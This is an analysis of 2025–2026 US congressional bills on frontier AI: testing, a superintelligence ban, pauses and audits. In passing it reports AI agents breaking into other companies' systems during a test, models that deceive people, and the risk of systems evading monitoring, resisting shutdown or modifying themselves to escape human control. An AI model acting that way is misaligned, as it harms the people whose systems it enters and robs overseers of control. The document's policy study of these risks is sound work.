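The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. This compute threshold depends only on how much calculation went into training a model, not on what the model can do. Its appeal is that a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody yet knows how capable the model will be.

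The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The bill doesn't exempt this resolution from the Senate's 60-vote hurdle or a veto, so changing the definition could be nearly as hard as passing a new law.

The duties apply to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Taking steps to start a training run is enough to make someone a covered developer. A company that substantially modified someone else's open model could also be covered.

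Artificial superintelligence has a separate definition. An AI system counts if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

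This definition only requires a system to "match" humans, so it sets a lower bar than the Future of Life Institute's, which requires AI to outperform all of them. An AGI that could also rewrite itself might qualify. Lawyers could easily dispute what "potentially" and "plausibly" mean, but no duty or fine depends on this definition, which only determines what the department has to study.

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" even more loosely, including any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator set a limit of 200. Here too the practical effect is limited, because the department would use the definition to collect data on how likely such incidents are. But data that mixed trivial failures with attempts to resist shutdown would help Congress little. The data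 would also cover scheming, threats to critical infrastructure, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets.

### What developers would have to do

The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Covered developers would have to participate and, on request, supply materials that may include:

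- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves
- the interface engine or other implementation
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

Under the bill, nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these obligations. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to the system outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing an open-source model.

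A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, with no maximum. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggested regulating developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, among others. A company at that threshold would lose 73% of its AI revenue to a year of minimum fines. A much larger company might be able to afford the minimum, which is a good argument for Anthropic's suggestion that penalties should grow with global revenue.

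The bar on deployment is limited because the tests have no pass mark. A developer that participated and supplied everything the department asked for could legally release a model even if it did badly on every test. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks. The main difference from licensing is that the department would have no power under the bill to refuse permission.

But the bill doesn't explain what "participate" involves or set a deadline for completing the tests. A slow or hostile department could perhaps delay a release by treating the developer's participation as incomplete.

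The tests would be standardized and partly classified. The department would have to try to jailbreak models (get them to ignore their safeguards) at least as skillfully as sophisticated attackers would. It would also arrange independent assessments "to the extent feasible" and draw up containment protocols and contingency plans.

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The bill would not itself impose licensing, but the Secretary would have to propose licensing requirements, standards and certification procedures, as well as ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The Secretary would also have to evaluate whether the tested systems could escape human oversight, approach superintelligence or pose existential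 risks.

If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the bill's program must propose ways for the government to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalizing an AI company would mean the government took ownership of it. The bill has no test for deciding when superintelligence seems likely to arise.

The bill does not mention a ban or a pause, but its aim of prevention and the phrase "other strategic measures" leave room for both. The department would have to study how to stop superintelligence, but it could only propose measures, and Congress would have to pass another law to adopt them.

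The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The duty to participate would presumably end with it.

### Which models the threshold would miss

The bill's threshold was meant to cover the most capable models, but by December 2026 some of them fell below it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said on the same day that some of the models had used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

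Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training costs, offered some guesses in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Applying the bill's threshold to those guesses gives the following result:

| Claude models | Training operations, by Nesov's guess | Would S. 2938 cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Probably below 10^26 | Probably not |
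| Opus 5.0 | Possibly below 10^26 | Unclear |
| Opus 5.5 | Probably above 10^26 | Probably |
| Fable and Mythos | Probably above 10^26 | Probably |

If one of the smaller models took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half the threshold, Anthropic could release it without giving the Energy Department anything, however well it performed. The company would still be a covered developer because of its larger models, but the ban on deployment would not apply to this model.

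Other companies mostly keep their numbers secret. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, the bill would require testing for a rival's model but exempt an equally capable Claude. It would also exempt more models every year as training methods improved, unless developers used the savings to build more capable ones.

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That would be awkward for Hawley and Blumenthal, who later cited hacking by AI agents as a reason to pass their bill. A lower threshold would have solved only part of the problem, because the bill's ban on deployment would not have applied to one of the two OpenAI models, which was unreleased. The bill also does not require companies to report such incidents.

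The bill's largest gap may be models that companies don't release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) pointed out that Kaplan's charts included three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Anthropic could use the November model for AI research without triggering the bill's restriction on deployment, even if training it took far more than 10^26 operations.

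#### Other possible triggers

The simplest change is to lower the threshold. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when California was writing its AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Its framework would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The hypothetical model above, at 5 × 10^25, exceeds the lower threshold, so Anthropic would have to test it.

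The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimated that this rule would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. The size test exempts universities and small companies, but a small company with a very efficient method could release a dangerous model untested. A threshold of 10^25 would also eventually become outdated, for the same reason as the present one.

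A law could instead cover models based on their capabilities. Anthropic's framework suggests that this may make sense over time, because the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall. But someone would have to test a model to learn whether the law requires tests. A law could address this by requiring every large developer to run a few inexpensive tests, then imposing stricter duties on the developer of any model that did well at, say, hacking or automated AI research.

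Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. If it were the only legal trigger, the law would miss important differences in capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three Claude models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also warned that limiting pretraining alone could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training with its own safety risks.

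Kaplan's alternative combines tests of what finished models can do, tests of how well they evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI. Kaplan suggested it for companies that want to control their own pace of development, but the last measure would be useful in a law because it directly concerns recursive self-improvement. That measure would also apply to models that a company never releases.

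### Arguments for and against the bill

Supporters mostly value the information the bill would produce. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praised the bill for requiring disclosure before deployment and for naming loss of control and scheming as things to test for. It also welcomed the senators' willingness to mention nationalization, which it took as a sign that they were serious about superintelligence. MIRI wants far stricter limits, and the paper admitted that the bill would not by itself prevent superintelligence, but said it would give the government people who know how to evaluate AI and a precedent for imposing costs on developers.

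MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building, Congress needs "to get serious about federal oversight". This argument does not depend on believing in superintelligence. It works well against companies that advertise the power of their future products while opposing regulation, but it is less persuasive to people who think the companies exaggerate.

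The MIRI author objected that the bill ignores superintelligence built abroad, and said the permanent plan should explain how the United States would get assurance about other countries. The author also objected that the bill requires no disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The bill gives the department slightly more power here than the author acknowledged. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, and refusing a request for information is itself punishable, so the department could arguably ask for materials before any release. But it would need to know what to ask for, and companies would have no duty to announce a new model.

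Opponents see the bill as the beginning of government control over which models reach the public. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. The magazine described the bill as requiring the department's "approval before deployment", but the text requires only participation and disclosure. Ball's criticism is fairer, because the word "participate" could leave a lot of discretion to an official who wanted to delay a model.

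Patrick Coyle, a blogger who covers security legislation, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, acknowledged that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the mandatory disclosures and the fine. He was sure it would grow into active regulation, partly because nothing in the text forbids that. But an agency generally needs authority from Congress to regulate, so the missing prohibition matters less than he suggested. The bill's stated purpose is also to prepare Congress to consider permanent rules, so its sponsors would be unlikely to object if it led to regulation.

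A more practical objection is that giving the government a copy of a model's weights would give spies another place to steal them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) made this objection when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put the same testing program in her own draft bill. Weights that cost billions of dollars to produce can fit on a thumb drive. The foundation counted 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014, and cited a July 2025 breach at a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

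This is a strong objection to the bill as written, because the text contains no security rules for the materials. Coyle also noted that the bill doesn't restrict whom the department may share them with or exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. That act already protects trade secrets and classified information, so the public would be unlikely to get a model's weights this way. Congress could fix the larger problem fairly easily, because the department doesn't have to request weights and an amendment could require it to test models on the developer's own computers.

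The foundation also thought the Energy Department was the wrong place for the tests. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, already evaluates models and has relationships with both the developers and the national laboratories. The Energy Department has scientists with security clearances and long experience handling nuclear secrets, which would help with classified tests. But the bill provides no new money, so the department would have to build the program in 90 days with staff and funds taken from other work, a problem the bill does not adequately address.

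The two sides disagree most about whether testing should be compulsory. In April 2026 the foundation called voluntary testing "a healthy equilibrium" that lets companies and officials cooperate. Three months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in weakened the case for letting companies decide what outsiders may examine, although compulsory tests might not have prevented it, since it happened during a test.

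*Reason* also argued that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products, and that Hawley's fears about jobs were overblown. The argument about jobs hardly affects the case for testing models for loss of control. The cost is harder to judge, because the leading developers already do extensive safety testing and the extra expense would depend on what the department asked for. *Reason* found the mention of nationalization ominous. A requirement to study nationalization does make it somewhat more likely, though Congress would have to approve it separately.

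By September 2026, some of the bill's supporters wanted more than it offered. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. S. 2938 has no binding safety standards and does not restrict internal use. The letter also asked that states remain free to pass stronger laws, and the bill meets that request because it does not mention preemption.

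### From the Commerce Committee to the September letter

The bill reached the Commerce Committee when both the Trump administration and the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, favored light regulation. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted it with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which emphasized innovation and removing barriers to AI.

The bill's only apparent progress came in March 2026, when Blackburn cosponsored it. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might give the bill enough influence to be considered, because she sat on the Commerce Committee and chaired one of its subcommittees. It also warned that the AI industry's opposition could stop the bill.

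In the same week, Sen. Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which ran to nearly 300 pages, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Title VI includes an Energy Department testing program with the same duty to participate and bar on deployment as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The draft gave the testing program a second chance of passing, but tied it to disputes over copyright, children's safety and political bias in AI, so a senator who liked the tests could easily have objected to something else in it.

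No other senator seems to have cosponsored the bill after Blackburn. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Blackburn, and no action after the referral to committee. Only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it.

After the summer's incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal tried again, writing to congressional leaders in mid-September 2026 to ask for a vote. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage AI agents could do, Solender reported. They wrote that industry-led evaluations were not enough and that "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer." If Congress had enacted the bill on the day they introduced it, the Energy Department's first plan for permanent oversight would have been due on September 24.

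The letter did not lead to a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and S. 2938 still had not received a vote by early December. By then Hawley was also working on his liability bill.

The idea of federal testing gained more support than the bill itself. On October 7, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework with a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell would normally be next in line to chair the committee when Democrats take over the Senate in January. In December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI, and S. 2938 was not among them. All three would create an evaluation program, but in the Commerce Department.

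## The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence, and calls for a pause

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department study how to prevent superintelligence. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed making it a crime to develop superintelligence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also stop work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote rules for it. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

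### Early support for a halt

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 seems to have drawn little response from members of Congress at first. The clearest legislative reference to it came five months later, when Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, cited it in support of a bill on data centers. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) attributes the Statement to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other tech leaders". That description leaves out conservative signatories such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who might have interested Republicans more. The document also quotes the 2023 pause letter.

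Sanders had announced the data center bill in a Senate speech on February 25, 2026. He spent most of the speech on jobs, inequality and children's use of AI companions, but also warned that people "could actually lose control over the planet", according to the Congressional Record (2026). He said he had failed physics in college and was relying on experts, including Hinton, who had told him there was a real chance of losing control. He said a moratorium would slow AI down enough "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

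The two sponsors announced the bill on March 25, presenting it as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). It would ban construction of new AI data centers and the export of AI chips to countries that do not regulate AI sufficiently. The moratorium would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, according to Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Energy Department would also have to publish financial, environmental and operational data about AI data centers.

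The data center moratorium is an indirect way to prevent superintelligence. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, and better training methods would let them do more with the same chips. The moratorium would also block data centers for uses that nobody considers dangerous. One political advantage over an ordinary pause is that companies would have a reason to lobby for a safety law, since they couldn't build new data centers until Congress passed one. The risk is that Congress would fail to agree on a law and the moratorium would last for years.

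Few Democrats wanted to slow AI down that spring. Mark Warner, who later tried to pass his own AI safety bill, called the moratorium approach "idiocy," saying China would move faster.

In August, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urging them to pause development and warning that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). He reminded them that each company had said it would stop if its systems became too risky to control.

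When Sanders and Casar announced their bill less than four weeks later, Sanders's office quoted promises from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, and OpenAI and Meta had made similar commitments in 2025. All three promises were conditional, and each company could say that its safeguards were still good enough. Sanders's office cited recent incidents in which, as all three companies had acknowledged, their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It added that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover its own breach. This is good evidence that some safeguards had failed. The promises are weak in that each company decides for itself whether a failure is serious enough to stop. The bill would take that decision away from the companies.

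### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar published a short summary of their bill on September 3 and unveiled the bill itself on September 23. It did not yet have a number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and news reports of the launch named no other sponsors.

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. Nobody could develop or deploy a system that met either definition.

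The first definition is based on performance. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later text is apparently narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call and the Associated Press also wrote of systems that exceed humans and did not mention systems that only match them.

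The second definition, based on danger, covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it ever tried.

The main provisions of the two versions compare as follows:

| | Summary of September 3 | Bill unveiled on September 23, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Performance that counts as superintelligence | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks |
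| Danger that counts as superintelligence | Could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
| AI covered by the pause | "Advanced AI", with no definition | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
| Regulator | A new cabinet-level agency | A Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Rules after the pause | "Model review processes" | Plans before development, approval before deployment, and a charter for each company |
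| Maximum prison sentence | 20 years | 20 years |

The September 3 wording closely resembles the definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, which also uses the phrase "match or exceed". But that definition also requires autonomy and the potential for self-modification. Sanders and Casar's performance test requires neither, so their definition is much broader. It could also determine whether someone goes to prison, while the definition in S. 2938 only determines what the Energy Department studies.

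The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. According to Roll Call, they include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and providing "uplift", or substantial help, in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Accounts differ on how the bill would treat systems with these abilities. Roll Call reported that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, while Stan described a system's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign. The difference matters because a ban on every system with one of these abilities would reach far beyond superintelligence.

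The sponsors' September 3 documents were just as inconsistent. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, but the press release listed systems with that ability among those the bill would ban.

In public, the sponsors have mostly talked about control. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. Sanders has defined it similarly. But under the bill's performance test, a system that outperformed people at most tasks would be illegal even if it shut down whenever asked.

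There is good reason to write the law this way, because an agency can measure a system's performance before it does any harm, while the surest proof that people can't control a system comes only after they have lost control of it. The drawback is that someone who agrees with what Casar says on television may be agreeing to a narrower ban than the one in the bill.

The ban is also stricter than the Statement that Sanders cited in March, which set conditions for lifting its prohibition. The bill's ban is permanent, so Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could build superintelligence, even if researchers learned how to control it.

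### The pause and the Department of Artificial Intelligence

The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, so the pause would cover some models that their bill would exempt. Anthropic's framework also uses 10^25 operations, but only as a trigger for testing.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The sponsors therefore set their limit close to the one in the 2023 pause letter, which used GPT-4 as its threshold. The best models had improved greatly since then, so a similar limit would stop much more of the industry's work.

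A company could try to stay under the threshold by training more efficiently. If methods became three times as efficient each year, it could reproduce the 5 × 10^25 model with fewer than 10^25 operations in about a year and a half. The ban on superintelligence would still apply to the new model, because neither of the ban's definitions refers to computing power. The best argument for having both provisions is that the definitions, although hard to apply, will last longer than the compute threshold, which is easy to apply but becomes outdated.

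According to Stan, the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so it would have no fixed end date. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, mostly by absorbing existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would instead have to hire many of its experts away from companies that pay much better.

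The condition would also be easy to manipulate. A Senate that supported the pause could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and a president who opposed it could declare the department ready and approve weak rules. Donald Trump would choose the first secretary if the bill became law before 2029. In the week of the bill's launch, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

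#### Approval and monitoring

The bill would later replace the pause with licensing. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice.

According to the summary, the regulator would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release. This would close the largest gap in S. 2938, its lack of limits on unreleased models. The regulator would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built despite the ban. Destroying it would be simple if it existed only on one company's computers but might be impossible if it had already copied itself elsewhere, so the bill depends mostly on catching dangerous systems early.

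#### Penalties

People who tried to violate or get around the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compared to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the government dissolves the company.

The comparison works better for the pause than for the ban. An engineer can estimate before training starts whether a model will need more than 10^25 operations, just as someone building a nuclear weapon knows they are building one. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A team could aim for a model slightly below human performance and accidentally build one above it. Prosecutors would probably struggle to convict such a team, unless it kept the model after learning what it could do.

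#### International agreements

The bill would make it US policy to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world, through agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on this. Casar has pointed to Cold War agreements as a model, an argument that is part of the dispute about China.

### Whether models on sale in 2026 would already qualify

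On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra matched human abilities broadly enough to fall under the ban described in the sponsors' summary.

Even if he was exaggerating, the September 3 wording very probably covered models already on sale. By late 2026, the best models were better than nearly everyone at programming and mathematics, and could answer expert questions in dozens of academic fields. They still made mistakes that few people would make, but a "broad range" of tasks doesn't have to include most tasks.

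The later wording is better, but the answer would still depend on which people and which tasks the department chose. Suppose it drew up a list of 100 cognitive tasks and tested a model with these results:

- The model beat the average adult at 80 tasks.
- It beat the average professional at 55.
- It beat the world's best specialist at 10.

The model won at more than half of the tasks, so it would be superintelligent by either of the first two standards, but not by the third. The department could also reverse the second result by adding 20 tasks at which professionals still win, because the model would then have won at only 55 of 120 tasks, which is less than half. The Future of Life Institute's definition avoids the first problem because it requires AI to outperform all humans, but it doesn't settle which tasks to include.

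The danger test is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely let a system try to disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer whether it could from narrower tests of hacking, deception, planning and weapons design. They would also have to decide how many copies of the model to assume, since the thousands of agents in OpenAI's hacking test could do things together that one agent could not. The summary's mention of "undermining" the US government could make the test much easier to meet, since a model that is good at hacking federal agencies might qualify.

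Current models meet the bill's provision on precursor characteristics more clearly than any other. Hobbhahn's testimony and Anthropic's 2025 safeguards suggest that some models already deceive people and that some might help to make biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued in November that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

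If the bill bans systems with these traits, the objection is correct. The sponsors could reply that a model that deceives its users or helps design weapons should not be on sale until its developer fixes it. That position is defensible, but it amounts to recalling some of the most popular software in the world, and the bill would be much harder to defend as a ban on something nobody has built yet. If the traits are only warning signs, most of the objection no longer applies.

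#### Who would decide

The summary says the new agency would enforce the ban, but the summary doesn't specify a test, score or comparison group for deciding whether a system is superintelligent. The agency would presumably have to choose them. Until the agency existed, no specialized regulator could make that decision, although the pause would stop most of the projects likely to require one.

In a criminal case, a court would make the final decision. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and a defendant could plausibly make that argument about "most domains or tasks". The sponsors could reduce the risk by making it a crime to ignore an order from the department about a particular system, so that the developer would know exactly what the law required.

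In the week of the launch, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported. This added to the confusion over terms, because Sanders and Casar wanted to reserve "superintelligence" for a kind of AI they would ban.

### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Atkinson's think tank, opposed the bill as soon as the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, said in a statement that "banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake". He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". Castro wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of better models. He also said the ban would give China an advantage.

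Castro overstated what the bill would ban permanently. Companies could still improve AI that stayed below the superintelligence line. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Many specialized medical models need far less computing power than the threshold. But Castro was responding to the September 3 announcement, when the threshold was low enough to include some existing models. Even under the later text, a two-year pause could delay by two years any treatment that depended on a more capable general model.

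Castro's point about speculative risks is harder to settle. No one has observed a superintelligent system, so any estimate of its danger is partly a guess. The Hugging Face incident involved much weaker models, and people stopped them. Supporters of a ban would say it makes no sense to wait for direct evidence if that evidence would be an irreversible loss of control. The dispute therefore depends on whether safety research can keep up while companies build stronger models. Castro assumed that it can, but his statement offered little evidence beyond the resources that companies and the government already devote to safety research.

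The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern, objected more mildly. Its leader, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. His response suggests that the sponsors could not count on support from everyone who wanted to slow the race.

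Some critics, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". He had earlier said cutting-edge AI was less regulated than the average food truck.

The reply is persuasive for dangerous products. A drug company can't decide for itself that a new medicine is safe enough to sell, and an aircraft maker needs the government to certify a new design. But this argument supports licensing more than it supports the permanent ban. Drug regulators approve a medicine if its benefits outweigh its risks, and the bill wouldn't let the department approve superintelligence on that basis.

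Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

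These employees took a professional risk by supporting a bill that could dissolve their employers, so their sincerity is easy to believe. Their forecasts may still be wrong, and a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think. Scholz was more cautious than the sponsors, saying that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to the Statement's conditional prohibition than to a permanent one.

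The Associated Press judged that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that the bill's sponsors saw the ban as a top priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress.

### Other members who moved toward a pause

Few members followed Sanders and Casar immediately. On the day they unveiled the bill, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for something short of a ban, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". After the midterm elections, a congresswoman called for both a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. By then, at least three of the 535 members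 of Congress had publicly supported a ban.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was the most important new supporter of a pause. In an interview on December 6, she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). It was the first time she had done so. She also proposed a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety. The next day, she published a video of her plan, *Now is the moment for action*, and wrote that the government needed to put guardrails on AI now, "not in a year or two".

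Slotkin, a former CIA analyst and a more moderate politician than Sanders, presented the pause as a matter of national security, whereas Sanders usually blames billionaires and "Big Tech oligarchs". Her argument might therefore appeal to senators who would never support a bill from Sanders, though her complaint that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing" was unlikely to win over many of them.

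Like Sanders's September bill, her pause would stop work on the most advanced models, and like his March bill, it would stop the construction of data centers. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have denied chips to any country without adequate AI rules, so a country could regain access by passing some. Slotkin instead named China, which makes her plan easier to defend against the charge that a pause would let China catch up.

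The larger difference is that Slotkin called for a pause, while Sanders also wants a permanent ban. A senator could support her plan and still think that the United States should build superintelligence once it knew how to do so safely. Her plan also avoids having to define superintelligence, although a law based on it would have to say which models count as the most advanced. If that law set a compute threshold of 10^25, its pause on models would cover the same training runs as the one in Sanders's bill. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

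## Bills to audit, license or slow frontier developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a long draft bill on catastrophic risk from AI five weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They wanted companies to keep building more capable models while outsiders checked their precautions. By December, members had written stricter bills that took the same approach, including one that would let the government limit how fast AI improves.

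### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

The June draft, which its sponsors named the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It incorporated older bipartisan bills on subjects such as cybersecurity, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains. Frontier AI companies would submit to audits by private organizations licensed by CAISI, and in exchange federal law would for three years override state laws that put obligations on AI developers, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

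Some companies disliked the audits. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Safety groups mostly disliked the override. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

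Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, agreed with parts of both views. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would preempt state laws so broadly. California, New York and Illinois already had laws on frontier developers, so even a good federal bill could leave the public worse off if it removed more protections than it added.

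Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. They kept the frontier provisions and left out most of the rest. The bill's original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats.

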